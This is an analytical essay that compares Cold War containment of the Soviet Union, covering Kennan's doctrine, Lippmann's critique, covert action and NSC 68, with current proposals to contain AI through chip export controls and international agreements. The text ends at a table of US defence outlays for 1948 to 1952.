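# Cold War Containment and Its Lessons for Containing AI

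## What containment meant and what people now want to contain

Containment was the policy by which the United States tried, from 1947 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, to stop Soviet power from spreading without going to war to destroy it. During the Cold War, the long rivalry that followed the Second World War, the United States and its allies, many of which joined it in the military alliance NATO from 1949, opposed the Soviet Union, which was aligned with the communist governments of Eastern Europe and, for a time, with communist China. The two main powers never fought each other in open war. They competed through alliances, aid, propaganda, spying, a nuclear arms race and wars in other countries, above all Korea and Vietnam.

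In the late 1940s, American officials could have withdrawn from European affairs, sought friendly terms with Moscow and lived with its expansion, or tried to push Soviet power back by force, which strategists called rollback. George Kennan, the diplomat who gave containment its name, proposed a middle course. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, whose journal printed his 1947 article, he argued that the United States should contain the Soviet Union rather than appease it or roll it back. Kennan expected that a Soviet Union unable to expand would change from within. The State Department's web page *Containment* quotes the result he hoped for: "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power."

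The word has since come back in two senses. Chinese officials use it to complain about American efforts to hold their country back. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, uses it for what he thinks people should do to AI.

### Some terms, and three aims

AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. Governments restrict trade in such technology through export controls, which forbid companies to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. In 2022, the Biden administration began to require licences for certain advanced chips bound for China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The chips matter because they supply compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. AI needs an enormous amount of compute, and only a few companies can make the chips. Engineers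 often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

A trained model is easier to move across borders than the hardware. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and border controls can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Much of the argument about halting AI is less about the models people use today than about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

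"Containing AI" can name three different aims:

- Containing a rival means denying a particular state access to the technology, as the United States did in November 2026 with a rule that, in the account of ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), restricts remote use of American chips through data centres in third countries.
- Containing spread means keeping the technology out of the hands of most actors, whoever they are, as Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan of 2024 would do by withholding essential inputs from states that stay outside an agreement.
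- Containing development means halting or slowing the creation of more capable versions, by everyone. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues came near to this in 2025 with a scheme in which states hold one another's AI infrastructure at risk of attack, so that none dares make a bid for superintelligence.

The last two plans appear in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a survey by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025).

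These aims restrict different people. A government that contains a rival can keep building AI as fast as it likes. The November rule works this way. It covers data centres that rent out "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That test does not slow American laboratories. Containing spread leaves the technology with a small group, which then has to defend its privilege to everyone else. Only containing development restricts the government that proposes it.

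One programme can have several aims. Besides the threat of sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to use AI to become more competitive, and they want to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. A country that took all of this advice would be developing AI quickly while warning others not to get too far ahead, and accepting the same warning from them. That may be workable, but success with one part would be little evidence that the others would work. Likewise, containment of the Soviet Union was directed at a rival, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. The first ended well for Washington, but that is weak evidence that anyone can keep model weights off the internet.

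### How to test an analogy

Two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, developed a procedure for making historical comparisons like this one. Their *Thinking in Time* (1986) examined how officials had used history in American policy decisions of the preceding decades. They found that officials too often went straight to discussing what to do, and settled the matter with a half-remembered precedent. Joe Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024) describes their remedy. Officials first separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume. When an analogy comes up, they list the similarities and differences between then and now. They also ask what new evidence would make them drop a presumption.

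The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* describes May's one-page method for examining an analogy. The analogy goes at the top of the page, with two columns below it headed "similar" and "different". May's advice was that anyone who cannot list at least three points in each column should consult a historian.

The book's success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. John F. Kennedy's advisers considered a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and its likeness to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor helped turn Kennedy against it. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Berlin blockade, which taught them less. Donato avoids crediting good history with ending the crisis, and one success by careful people cannot show that their method made the difference. Neustadt and May supported Harry Truman's decision to send troops to South Korea in 1950 but, as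 The New York Review of Books noted in its review, faulted his taste for false analogies. A policy can be right even when the historical comparison behind it is wrong, so the outcome alone is a poor test of the comparison.

They also warned against relying on a single precedent, which the political scientist Alexander George considered the book's central point. For AI, that is a reason to look at more than Kennan's doctrine. The same governments also tried to control nuclear technology and the sale of dual-use goods, and in some respects those efforts resemble AI policy more closely than the contest with the Soviet Union does.

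Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examined how analogies affect the reasoning of the people who use them. Jon Finer, a later head of the State Department planning office that Kennan founded, recalls Khong in his essay *George Kennan* as a graduate adviser whose work built on Neustadt and May. Khong's main case was the American choice in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He argued that people first use an analogy to diagnose a situation, including how much is at stake and what sort of remedy it calls for. They then use it to judge how likely each option is to work, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong. Lyndon Johnson's advisers used the Korean War for much of this. They concluded from it that they faced aggression from outside, that American troops could stop it, and that pressing too hard on the North might bring in China. Khong argued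 that people tend to pick a precedent because it comes easily to mind and looks right on the surface, and that they hold on to it even when the evidence turns against it.

Politicians surely sometimes decide first and find the precedent afterwards. Finer, who observed the Obama administration from inside, thought officials appealed to history both to win internal arguments and to get the answer right. Khong argued that the Korean comparison was more than an excuse, because it helps explain the particular form of intervention Johnson chose.

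Leaders often describe AI as an arms race, and that description may similarly imply a response. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, traces the reasoning that any country falling behind will lose standing as a great power, so every country should speed up, even at some loss of safety. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reserve the label for military applications rather than AI competition as a whole, because an arms race is about weapons and AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy.

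### How much AI governance already borrows

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on the nuclear domain to give advice about AI, and found 43. Hatz defined that domain broadly, including deterrence, arms races and other Cold War dynamics, on the ground that one can't understand nuclear history without them. One group of works covers the early nuclear years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first proposals for international control after World War II. Another covers strategy between rival powers. The others cover models of international institutions and agreements, or lessons in domestic safety regulation.

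Some AI proposals also borrow their names from the Cold War. "Chips for Peace" echoes Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. Hendrycks and colleagues call their scheme of mutual threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after Mutual Assured Destruction, in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after being struck first. Another group proposes an "NPT+", after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz cites ten works that discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, as a model for AI, though most studies of the idea also stress its limits.

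The count of 43 cannot show what share of AI governance research relies on nuclear precedents, because Hatz chose works that use them and left out those that mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case. Some of the most important existing rules have other origins. The European Union's AI Act, for example, draws on product safety law. Hatz does judge that nuclear models dominate proposals dealing with global catastrophe and international security, which is the part of the field where talk of containment belongs. Oddly, Kennan's doctrine is not among the survey's four areas. Researchers have studied the Cold War's bombs, treaties and inspectors at length, but the policy that surrounded them much less.

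Set out in May's two columns, the points that recur in this literature look like this:

| Similar | Different |
|---|---|
| Both have civilian and military uses | AI has uses across the whole economy; a nuclear weapon is a narrow military tool |
| Both grew out of scientific breakthroughs | AI is software; nuclear work needs physical material |
| Both promise strategic advantage | Private companies lead in AI; governments controlled early nuclear work |
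| Both could do harm on a global scale | Governments lack the shared view of AI's risks that Hiroshima gave them of the bomb's |

The comparison easily passes May's test, which suggests that counting is not enough. A difference matters if it affects what made the old policy work. Many people, for example, treat AI chips as the new uranium. Both are physical inputs that pass through few hands, and the case for governing AI through hardware rests on that similarity. But chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Releasing a trained model's weights also has no nuclear equivalent, and that difference alone could undo much of what control over chips achieves.

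Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that most of its uses do not require a close match. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategy, and they can use it to make bold proposals respectable and to warn of what will fail. This seems right for the first two uses, but judging by the survey's own examples, I think warnings need a closer match. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy because it saw the proposal as an attempt to lock in American dominance. That failure is a warning for AI only if today's rivals would have the same suspicion for the same reason.

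### Four questions for the record

A study of the Cold War should therefore look for causes, and four questions help to find them. One is who interprets the doctrine. Kennan later protested that readers had mistaken a political idea for a military one. "Containing AI" can mean any of three things, so it leaves officials at least as much room to interpret it.

Another question is what makes the policy grow. It can grow through militarization, in which the main tools and budget shift from diplomacy and economics to armed force, or through mission creep, in which its aims, targets or tools gradually widen beyond those first justified. The chip rule of November 2026 was part of a policy aimed at China, but it also added licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

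Containment also depends on allies' cooperation. A country can deny a rival only what the rival cannot buy elsewhere, so every other supplier has to give up sales too, for years, and sometimes without feeling threatened itself.

The last question is what sustains a containment policy and what allows it to end. Kennan's version could end once the Soviet Union broke up or mellowed, because it would then have succeeded. A government can do either, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a technology.

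## 1946 to 1949: what Kennan proposed and how others read it

Kennan made the case for containment twice, first in secret and then under a pseudonym. In February 1946 he was running the American embassy in Moscow when Joseph Stalin gave a speech reviving the Marxist doctrine that capitalism leads to war. Kennan thought the speech routine, but it alarmed Washington, and the State Department asked him what to expect. He replied on 22 February with a cable of just over 5,000 words, soon known as the Long Telegram. The public version was *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947), which *Foreign Affairs* printed that July over the signature "X". By then Kennan was the first director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. Within days, a New York Times columnist pointed out how closely X's views matched secret government papers. Kennan's name leaked, and readers took the article for official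 policy.

### The argument

Kennan first traced Soviet leaders' hostility to causes inside Russia. C. Ben Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment* (1976), a study of Kennan's papers from 1944 to 1947, identifies three in the Long Telegram: traditional Russian nationalism, the insecure psychology of Stalin's circle, and Marxist-Leninist ideology, which gave the leaders a respectable excuse for fear and cruelty. In the article, Kennan added that the Communist Party had once justified its dictatorship by pointing to the capitalists who remained in Russia. After announcing that it had eliminated them, the party needed another justification. It could not admit that ordinary Russians might oppose it, so it pointed to capitalist enemies abroad. Millions of people in the party and the police owed their positions to that supposed threat and had to maintain belief in it.

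If this was right, the West could not end the hostility by being friendlier, since Western behaviour had not caused it. But the encyclopedia essay *Reflections on Kennan's original meaning*, from American Foreign Relations, faults Kennan's article for playing down Russian history and ignoring Western hostility. If Western hostility did matter, a hard line might help to produce the conduct it was meant to restrain.

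Kennan thought Soviet leaders were hostile but cautious. In his view, they had no timetable because they believed capitalism would collapse in any case, and Lenin had taught them not to gamble with what the revolution had already won. Kennan compared their political action to a stream that flows wherever it can and settles when it meets a barrier. In his 1946 "Long Telegram" to Secretary of State James Byrnes, he wrote that Soviet power, unlike Hitler's Germany, did not follow fixed plans or take unnecessary risks, and that it usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. He therefore thought the United States could solve the problem "without recourse to any general military conflict". But because Soviet leaders were patient, one defeat would not discourage them, so American policy had to stay steady even as voters' moods changed.

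Kennan also wanted American officials to avoid bluster and to phrase their demands so that Moscow could give way without humiliation. The 1946 crisis in Iran illustrates this approach. Soviet troops stayed there after 2 March, the date by which the wartime allies had agreed to leave. The United States protested, the dispute brought Moscow bad publicity at the United Nations, and Washington sent the battleship *Missouri* to the eastern Mediterranean. By 25 March the Soviet government had agreed to pull out. Wright considers this the first test of containment, and a success. Kennan regretted only that three American reporters had ridden into the city of Tabriz in the first jeep and a consul had made a tactless speech, which seemed to rub in the defeat. The episode fits Kennan's theory, but nobody can tell from it whether the diplomacy, the publicity or the battleship led the Soviets to withdraw.

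In the last step of his argument, Kennan explained how containment could succeed. He asked his readers to suppose that the West contained Soviet power for ten to fifteen years, and he considered what those years would do to Russia. War and forced industrialization had exhausted the population. Heavy industry had outgrown the rest of the economy, and the country lacked a proper highway network. Supreme power had changed hands only once, from Lenin to Stalin, and that transfer had taken twelve years to consolidate and killed millions of people. Party membership had doubled since the last congress, some eight years before, while the same few men stayed at the top. Rivals for the succession might appeal to these new members, who had learned to obey but not to compromise. Because the party tolerated no independent organizations, nothing else would hold the country together if the party split.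 Kennan thought the Soviet Union could then turn overnight from one of the strongest countries into one of the weakest.

Kennan thought Americans could add to the strain on the Soviet regime until it broke up or mellowed, mostly through what they did at home. Communist morale depended on the belief that capitalism was decaying, and that belief would look foolish if the United States managed its own affairs well and avoided the depression that Moscow kept predicting. He did not claim that Americans could bring down the regime by themselves.

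Kennan described a movement that could wait indefinitely, but predicted that it could not bear indefinite frustration. He reconciled these claims by distinguishing what Soviet leaders believed from the condition of the country they ruled. The leaders felt no hurry, but their society might have less time than they thought. The argument is coherent, but it makes the whole forecast depend on the claim about internal decay, which Kennan admitted he could not prove. He gave good reasons to expect a crisis eventually, but no particular reason to expect one within fifteen years.

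### What "counter-force" could mean

Kennan wrote that the West could contain Soviet pressure by applying "counter-force at a series of constantly shifting geographical and political points". Near the end of the article he called for "unalterable counter-force at every point" where the Russians encroached on the interests of a peaceful world, but he never defined "counter-force".

A reader could take Kennan's "counter-force" to mean aid, diplomacy and propaganda, because some of the points where it would be applied were political, Kennan warned against threats, and the American measures he discussed were information work and good government at home. Another reader could just as easily take it to mean armies, because it was to be applied at "every point" and the Long Telegram had advised having "sufficient force" and showing a readiness to use it. On both readings the points would shift with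 Soviet policy, so Moscow would choose where the next contest took place.

Kennan was more specific in his lectures. In September 1946, while teaching at the National War College in Washington, he described four kinds of measures short of war: psychological, economic, political and diplomatic. He thought economic pressure on the Soviet Union itself would work slowly but could make life uncomfortable for the smaller countries in its orbit. In this period he also spoke of a counter-force of hope and idealism. He expected such measures to be enough, provided the United States kept "a preponderance of strength" in the world. Wright regards that condition as crucial because it shows that the peaceful measures needed military power behind them.

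### The Marshall Plan and the Truman Doctrine

In government, Kennan worked on a narrower policy than defending every point. His planning staff's first task was European recovery. In its report of 23 May 1947, the staff attributed Western Europe's troubles to the war and the division of the continent. It recommended that American aid target the economic distress that communists were exploiting, rather than communism itself, and that the Europeans draw up the programme. The report became one of the basic documents behind the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe.

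Wright recounts that Kennan advised offering Marshall Plan aid to all of Europe on terms that Moscow would probably reject, so that the Soviet Union would take the blame for dividing the continent. Moscow rejected the terms and set up its own economic programme in the East. The Cold War grew worse, even though containment relied here on money rather than arms.

Kennan was selective about places as well. In March 1947 he told his War College students that he could think of no country except France that deserved a commitment like the one then planned for Greece, and he ruled out China because he considered its problems unmanageable. In his memoirs he explained that only five regions had the industrial strength to matter strategically: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley, Japan and the Soviet Union itself. On that view, containment would mainly require keeping Moscow from gaining a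 second region. Wright, however, found no direct evidence that Kennan already thought in these terms when he wrote the article. By May 1947 Kennan had also become less selective, wanting aid for Western Europe as a whole and willing to consider Korea.

Harry Truman's public language had no such limits. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey. On 12 March Truman asked Congress for aid to both. He described a struggle between two ways of life, and promised American support to free peoples "resisting attempted subjugation by armed minorities or by outside pressures". This promise, which became known as the Truman Doctrine, covered revolutions as well as invasions and excluded no region.

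Kennan had seen a draft of Truman's speech six days before Truman gave it. Joseph Jones, who wrote the draft, recalled that Kennan objected to its ideological contrast and its open-ended commitment. Kennan supported helping Greece, with only a little military aid, but opposed any aid to Turkey because it bordered the Soviet Union. According to Jones, he was appalled and feared Moscow might declare war. Kennan wrote his own version of the speech, but his superiors had already decided. In August he was still telling two senior officials that the government should try to forget Truman's promise because it lacked the means to keep it.

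But Kennan was not always the cautious one. On 28 March, in a discussion at the War College, he warned that if Moscow gained a hold on the Near East, then Italy, France, Spain and Portugal might go communist and Britain might turn isolationist. Wright calls this Kennan's version of the domino theory, the idea that one country's fall would bring down others. In the same discussion, Kennan welcomed the new policy for combining military strength with political action. He also could have made his article more precise after Truman's speech, since he did not send off the final text until April, a month later, but he left "every point" in it. Readers therefore had some reason to treat the speech and the article as one doctrine.

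### Lippmann's objection

The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked Kennan's article in a series of columns for the *New York Herald Tribune* in September and October 1947, later published together as *The Cold War*. He called containment a "strategic monstrosity". He argued that if the United States had to answer Soviet pressure wherever it appeared, Moscow would decide where American resources went. Many of those places lay around the edges of the Soviet Union, where Americans would have to depend on "disorganized, disunited, feeble or disorderly nations, tribes and factions". Lippmann expected a series of military holding actions with no end in sight.

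Some of this criticism depends on reading counter-force as military force, but much of it does not. A country can overextend itself with money and guarantees as well as with troops, and a weak client can waste either kind of support. The complaint about ceding the initiative follows directly from Kennan's phrase about shifting points.

Lippmann got Kennan's role wrong. He attributed the Truman Doctrine to Kennan, who had tried to tone it down, and gave him no credit for the Marshall Plan, which both men admired. *The Lessons of Containment*, a later assessment of Lippmann's book, argues that he was right that the Cold War would expose the United States to great evils, but wrong to think that the country could not or should not accept them to avoid worse ones. This objection is about whether the evils were worth accepting, and it does not refute Lippmann's account of how they would arise.

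Privately, Kennan agreed with much of Lippmann's critique. Larison, in *Kennan and the Pitfalls of Containment*, quotes the historian Fredrik Logevall's judgement that Kennan shared Lippmann's view that Moscow's outlook was defensive and that strategists had to distinguish core areas from peripheral ones. In an April 1948 letter to Lippmann that he drafted but never sent, Kennan wrote, "The Russians don't want to invade anyone." He argued that they preferred to work through local communists, and that the best defence was healthy political life in the countries under attack. He called it absurd to imagine that containment required American forces to defend every country the United States supported, since that would mean keeping vast armies abroad. Wright notes that Lippmann had made the same point.

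Kennan still supported his policy. In the same draft he asked what was wrong with containment, and he listed Iran, Greece, Turkey and the new spirit in Western Europe among its successes. He accepted Lippmann's standards and believed he had met them. But his State Department position made him reluctant to explain himself publicly, and he didn't do so until 1967. For twenty years, people who wanted to know what containment meant had to rely on an ambiguous article, a sweeping presidential speech and a famous critic who treated the two as one policy.

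### Did readers misunderstand him?

Kennan replied in his memoirs, admitting that the article's language had been "careless and indiscriminate" and explaining that he had meant "the political containment of a political threat". He was also embarrassed by its tone, which reminded him of pamphlets about communist conspiracies issued by alarmed congressional committees.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis largely accepted this explanation. He reassessed containment in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1977, on the thirtieth anniversary of Kennan's article. According to a hostile account on History News Network, he restored Kennan's image as a wise statesman. Gaddis later complained that some scholars, including Wright, had put too much weight on a "misleading" article. That is a fair warning about the article but a weak objection to Wright, who worked largely from Kennan's lectures, letters and official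 papers.

Those papers contain a good deal about military force. In September 1946 Kennan told State Department staff that wise policies should allow the United States to contain the Russians "both militarily and politically for a long time to come". In January 1947 he told a committee of the US Chamber of Commerce that the country needed air superiority, a monopoly of atomic weapons and a small, mobile task force for limited wars. In April, at the Air War College, he estimated that ten good hits with atomic bombs could practically cripple the Soviet Union's ability to make war.

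Kennan objected to Wright's use of this material and doubted that he had ever spoken of "preventive war", meaning an attack to forestall a future threat. In *A Reply to George F. Kennan*, Wright printed Kennan's answer to a question at the Air War College. Kennan said that the United States would be justified in considering a preventive war if Soviet war-making potential grew considerably faster than its own, but that he saw a good chance of a peaceful solution. His answer shows that he had considered such a war, as Wright maintained, but not that he wanted one.

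Wright's evidence on Greece is weaker. He quoted Kennan as suggesting, in December 1947, "very careful consideration" of sending American combat troops, but conceded in his reply that the words came from an official's notes and were not a direct quotation. In the fuller passage, Kennan warns that the United States might find it hard to withdraw, and then remarks that southern Greece would be easier to defend than the north. This reads more like caution than advocacy, although someone flatly opposed to sending troops would have had little reason to discuss where to put them.

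Another historian, Eduard Mark, argued against Gaddis in 1978 that Kennan's record for 1949 and 1950 contains evidence of military containment. Mark had already observed that political and military containment do not exclude each other, which resolves much of the quarrel. Kennan plainly wanted American military superiority in the background, though his memoirs obscure this, and on his own theory Moscow would have had little reason to retreat without it. But he did not want armies to be the main instrument of the policy, and he was saying so before Lippmann criticized him. In May 1947 he told military audiences that the "big stick" was only part of the formula and that the two sides were fighting primarily a political war. He did not invent the distinction in hindsight, though he later made it sound clearer than it had been.

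Early evidence also supports his claim that containment was meant to lead to talks. In February 1948 he predicted that if Congress passed the Marshall Plan, Americans would be able to do business with the Russians within six months. Frank Costigliola makes this expectation central to his biography, *Kennan: A Life Between Worlds* (2023). Costigliola writes that Kennan treated containment as a "postulate", meaning that the West would first limit Soviet political expansion in Western Europe by economic and political means, and then negotiate. In his account, officials turned it into an "axiom", a lasting state of tension that brought some stability, kept military spending going and increased Washington's influence over its allies. Christopher McKnight Nichols quotes the passage in a 2024 roundtable on the book, introduced by Kristin Ahlberg (2024).

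Costigliola nevertheless argues that frustration and ambition led Kennan to exaggerate the Soviet menace in his two famous texts, and he reports that Kennan, near death, admitted responsibility for the militarizing of containment. Jeremi Suri, another contributor to the roundtable, doubts that Kennan ever really turned against the policy. At a seminar in February 1968, two years after testifying in the Senate against the Vietnam War, Kennan defended early containment and was rude to two historians who criticized it. Suri believes Kennan thought the strategy was sound but others had carried it out badly. Costigliola replies that Kennan was loyal to his colleagues from the Truman years. Either way, Kennan had a stake in how people remembered 1947, which is a reason to trust his papers from the time more than his later explanations.

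Logevall, in a review of Costigliola's book excerpted in History News Network's *The Ghosts of Kennan and Lessons of the Cold War*, recalls that the evidence available to historians around 1990 suggested Kennan had been more hawkish early on than he later claimed. Historians held off final judgement until they could see his diaries, which ran to more than 8,000 pages, but the diaries turned out to contain virtually nothing of consequence from 1946 or 1947.

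### Who settled the meaning

The importance of Kennan's wording can be overstated. Logevall points out that by the Potsdam conference of mid-1945, American officials had already decided to keep Soviet power from moving further west, or into Japan, Iran or Turkey. He calls this "containment in all but name". *Truman Defeats Kennan*, a review of a book about Truman's part in the early Cold War, credits the president with defining containment. Bunk's *The Enigma of George Kennan* raises the possibility that forces much larger than one diplomat drove the conflict. Even Wright, who holds Kennan partly responsible for the Cold War mentality, thinks American policy would have followed the same course without him.

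If they are right, a more careful article would not have prevented a more military policy. Kennan's loose wording did make that policy harder for him to resist, because officials who wanted to do more could cite him, and he had published no limits they would have to break. In Larison's account, Kennan had named the doctrine but lacked the authority to enforce his version of it. Truman and his senior advisers had chosen the words that went to Congress, and Congress supplied the money.

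Kennan had stated containment so loosely that its meaning depended on the people who funded it and carried it out, and by the end of 1949 few of them were listening to him. He had proposed that American and Soviet forces both withdraw from a reunited, neutral Germany, and he had tried to stop the creation of NATO. He lost both arguments after Dean Acheson became secretary of state in January 1949. Kennan was leaving the State Department when its officials wrote NSC 68, the April 1950 paper that called for a large military build-up and described it as containment.

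## 1948 to 1953: how containment became a military programme

The first large addition to the tools of containment, covert action, came from Kennan himself. In 1947 the American government could resist communism openly, with aid and diplomacy, or go to war, and officials wanted something in between. According to a history of the CIA in the *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976) of the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, Truman put the State Department in charge of secret propaganda in November 1947. He reversed the decision within three weeks because George Marshall, the secretary of state, feared that exposure would discredit both American diplomacy and the Marshall Plan. In December the National Security Council, the committee of senior officials that advises the president, gave the job to the new CIA. A third of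 the agency's staff had served in the wartime secret service, and the agency had funds it could spend without going back to Congress.

The agency started in Italy, where Communists and Socialists were running together in the election of April 1948. Sarah-Jane Corke, in *George Kennan and the Inauguration of Political Warfare*, puts American spending there on propaganda and other political operations at between $10 million and $20 million. The Christian Democrats won with 48.5 per cent of the vote. Officials took the result as proof that the method worked, although the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia two months earlier had probably frightened many Italian voters anyway.

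### The covert office

In May 1948 Kennan's planning staff proposed going much further. Its paper defined political warfare as the use of every means short of war, including committees of refugees from the Soviet bloc, help for anti-communists in threatened countries, sabotage and guerrilla units. The Council accepted most of this in June, in directive NSC 10/2. According to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, the directive replaced "psychological" operations with "covert" ones, meaning activities that the government sponsors against hostile states or groups but can plausibly deny. The Council created an office inside the CIA to run them, but let the secretary of state choose its head. Officials soon gave the office an uninformative name, the Office of Policy Coordination.

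Most accounts attribute NSC 10/2 to the alarms of that spring: the Czech coup, a March cable from the American commander in Europe warning that war might come with "dramatic suddenness", and the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. Corke objects that the blockade began almost a week after the Council acted, and argues that the directive owed more to Kennan's wish to take these operations away from the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter. Kennan had tried to stop a plan to send propaganda into the Soviet bloc by radio and balloon, which he thought too aggressive, and Hillenkoetter had told his staff to ignore him. This quarrel explains why a proposal appeared when it did, but explains less well why the rest of the Council agreed within seven weeks. The alarms surely helped secure that agreement.

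Kennan meant to keep the office small and under close control. He had asked for a staff of eight. In August 1948 he told Hillenkoetter that he would want specific knowledge of the objectives of every operation, and that he would take responsibility for whether each one was politically desirable. He later testified that he and his colleagues had expected the government to go whole years without needing the office.

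The CIA's Office of Policy Coordination began by working with refugees, trade unions and newspapers in Western Europe. In 1949 it had 302 employees, a budget of $4.7 million and staff at seven stations abroad. By 1952 it had 2,812 employees, another 3,142 people on contract overseas, a budget of $82 million and staff at 47 stations. The Church Committee gave the Korean War as one cause of this growth. Between the fiscal years 1950 and 1951, the number of employees rose from 584 to 1,531, mostly because of paramilitary work in the Far East, where the office was now supporting guerrillas.

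The other causes the committee identified had less to do with events abroad. A permanent office has to pay salaries and request its budget in advance, and it needs operations in progress to justify next year's request. The Office of Policy Coordination organized its work into projects and promoted its officers according to how many they started and how important these looked. Almost nobody was checking the operations, because the founders had assumed they would be exceptional and had set up no procedure for approving them one by one. The office's head, Frank Wisner, met Kennan and a general from the Defense Department about once a week, and they talked in general terms. Corke concludes that Kennan had accepted responsibility for keeping the operations in line with foreign policy and then failed to do so. This was ordinary bureaucratic mission creep, and much of it could have happened without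 any change in doctrine.

Kennan came to regret the covert office. "It did not work out at all the way I had conceived it," he told the Senate committee in 1975. In *Morality and Foreign Policy*, Kennan (1985) wrote that he was sorry the government had ever set up such facilities, because secrecy and duplicity were out of character for the United States. But the Wilson Center's *George Kennan: "Father" of Free Europe Committee* finds no sign that he regretted the Free Europe Committee, through which the office paid for Radio Free Europe's broadcasts to Eastern Europe. In the late 1960s he told an official of another such group that the CIA's secret funding of culture had never troubled his conscience. He distinguished such work from paramilitary operations, though his staff's 1948 paper had proposed both.

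### NSC 68

Covert operations cost little compared with what followed. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, despite American secrecy and years before most officials in Washington had expected it. In October the Chinese Communists proclaimed the People's Republic. On 31 January 1950 Truman approved research towards a hydrogen bomb and asked for a review of American aims and strategy in light of Soviet atomic weapons. Paul Nitze, a former Wall Street banker who had just succeeded Kennan as head of the Policy Planning Staff, led the review.

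James Graham Wilson's biography *America's Cold Warrior* (2024) shows Nitze in control of NSC 68 throughout its drafting, though he did not write every word. He worked closely with the armed services and kept the draft from Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, who had promised Truman he would hold spending down. Johnson learned of it only on the morning of 22 March, when he was due to discuss its conclusions with Secretary of State Acheson. He refused to hear them and walked out. The paper went to the president on 7 April.

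Much of NSC-68 was consistent with Kennan's views. Nitze's team kept the aims of a November 1948 Council paper that reflected his thinking. They hoped that Soviet society would change from within, and they advised leaving Moscow room to retreat without losing face. They rejected preventive war, partly because an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender and partly because they thought it would corrupt the country that launched it. They differed from Kennan mainly over how great the danger was and how to respond.

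The National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950) attributed to Soviet leaders a design to dominate Europe and Asia and to destroy any power that stood in the way. It concluded that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere", and gave Czechoslovakia as an example. The West lost little materially in the 1948 coup there, because Moscow could already draw on the country's resources, but *NSC-68* counted the end of Czechoslovakia's free institutions as the greater damage. Kennan had ranked places by their industry, but under *NSC-68*'s reasoning a poor or remote country could matter as much as a rich one, because its fall might shake confidence everywhere else.

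Nitze's team expected that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. American bombs would then be less of a deterrent to smaller attacks, and the United States had too few conventional forces to stop them. If one came at any of several weak points, the president might have to choose between giving way and starting a global war. The team wanted forces large enough to defeat such attacks without a wider war.

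NSC 68 also argued that the United States could afford to rearm. By its figures, the country produced about $250 billion of goods and services a year, against $65 billion for the Soviet Union, but spent only 6 or 7 per cent of its output on its military, while the Soviet Union spent nearly 14 per cent. Some 4.75 million Americans were out of work. Rearmament might put idle workers and factories to use, and according to the paper it need not lower living standards.

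Some officials who read the draft were unconvinced. Willard Thorp, who handled economic affairs at the State Department, replied that the economic gap was widening in America's favour. William Schaub of the Bureau of the Budget thought the paper underrated American strength in almost every field. Both had a point, since the Soviet Union had a quarter of America's output and was unlikely to dominate the world. Nitze answered that Moscow was putting a far larger share of its output into arms and the means of making them.

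NSC 68 gave no cost estimate, although Nitze's group had in mind about $50 billion a year for defence and related programmes, when the defence budget was around $13 billion. In 1953 Nitze told a seminar of former officials that if the paper had included that figure, "we never would have gotten the concurrences". NSC 68 instead said that budgetary considerations would have to give way because the country's independence might be at stake.

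### Korea and the budget

Truman did not approve NSC-68. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC-68*, the lack of a cost estimate unnerved him, and he asked for one. On 4 May 1950 he told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller than the current one. Officials were still working on the estimate when North Korean troops invaded South Korea on 25 June.

Acheson had publicly placed Korea outside America's defensive perimeter in January 1950. When North Korea invaded the South that June, Nitze at first opposed sending troops because he thought the United States lacked the means, but Truman had already decided to fight. The invasion reminded his administration of Hitler's attack on Poland in 1939. Over the summer Truman asked Congress for an extra $10 billion for the armed forces and $4 billion for military aid, mostly to NATO countries. He approved NSC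 68 on 30 September. In December, after China had entered the war, he asked for another $16.8 billion and declared a national emergency.

The historical tables of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget agency, show what the government actually spent on national defence. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1950, which ended five days after the invasion, serves as the last prewar year.

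| Fiscal year | National defence outlays (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1948 | 9.1 |
| 1949 | 13.2 |
| 1950 | 13.7 |
| 1951 | 23.6 |
| 1952 | 46.1 |
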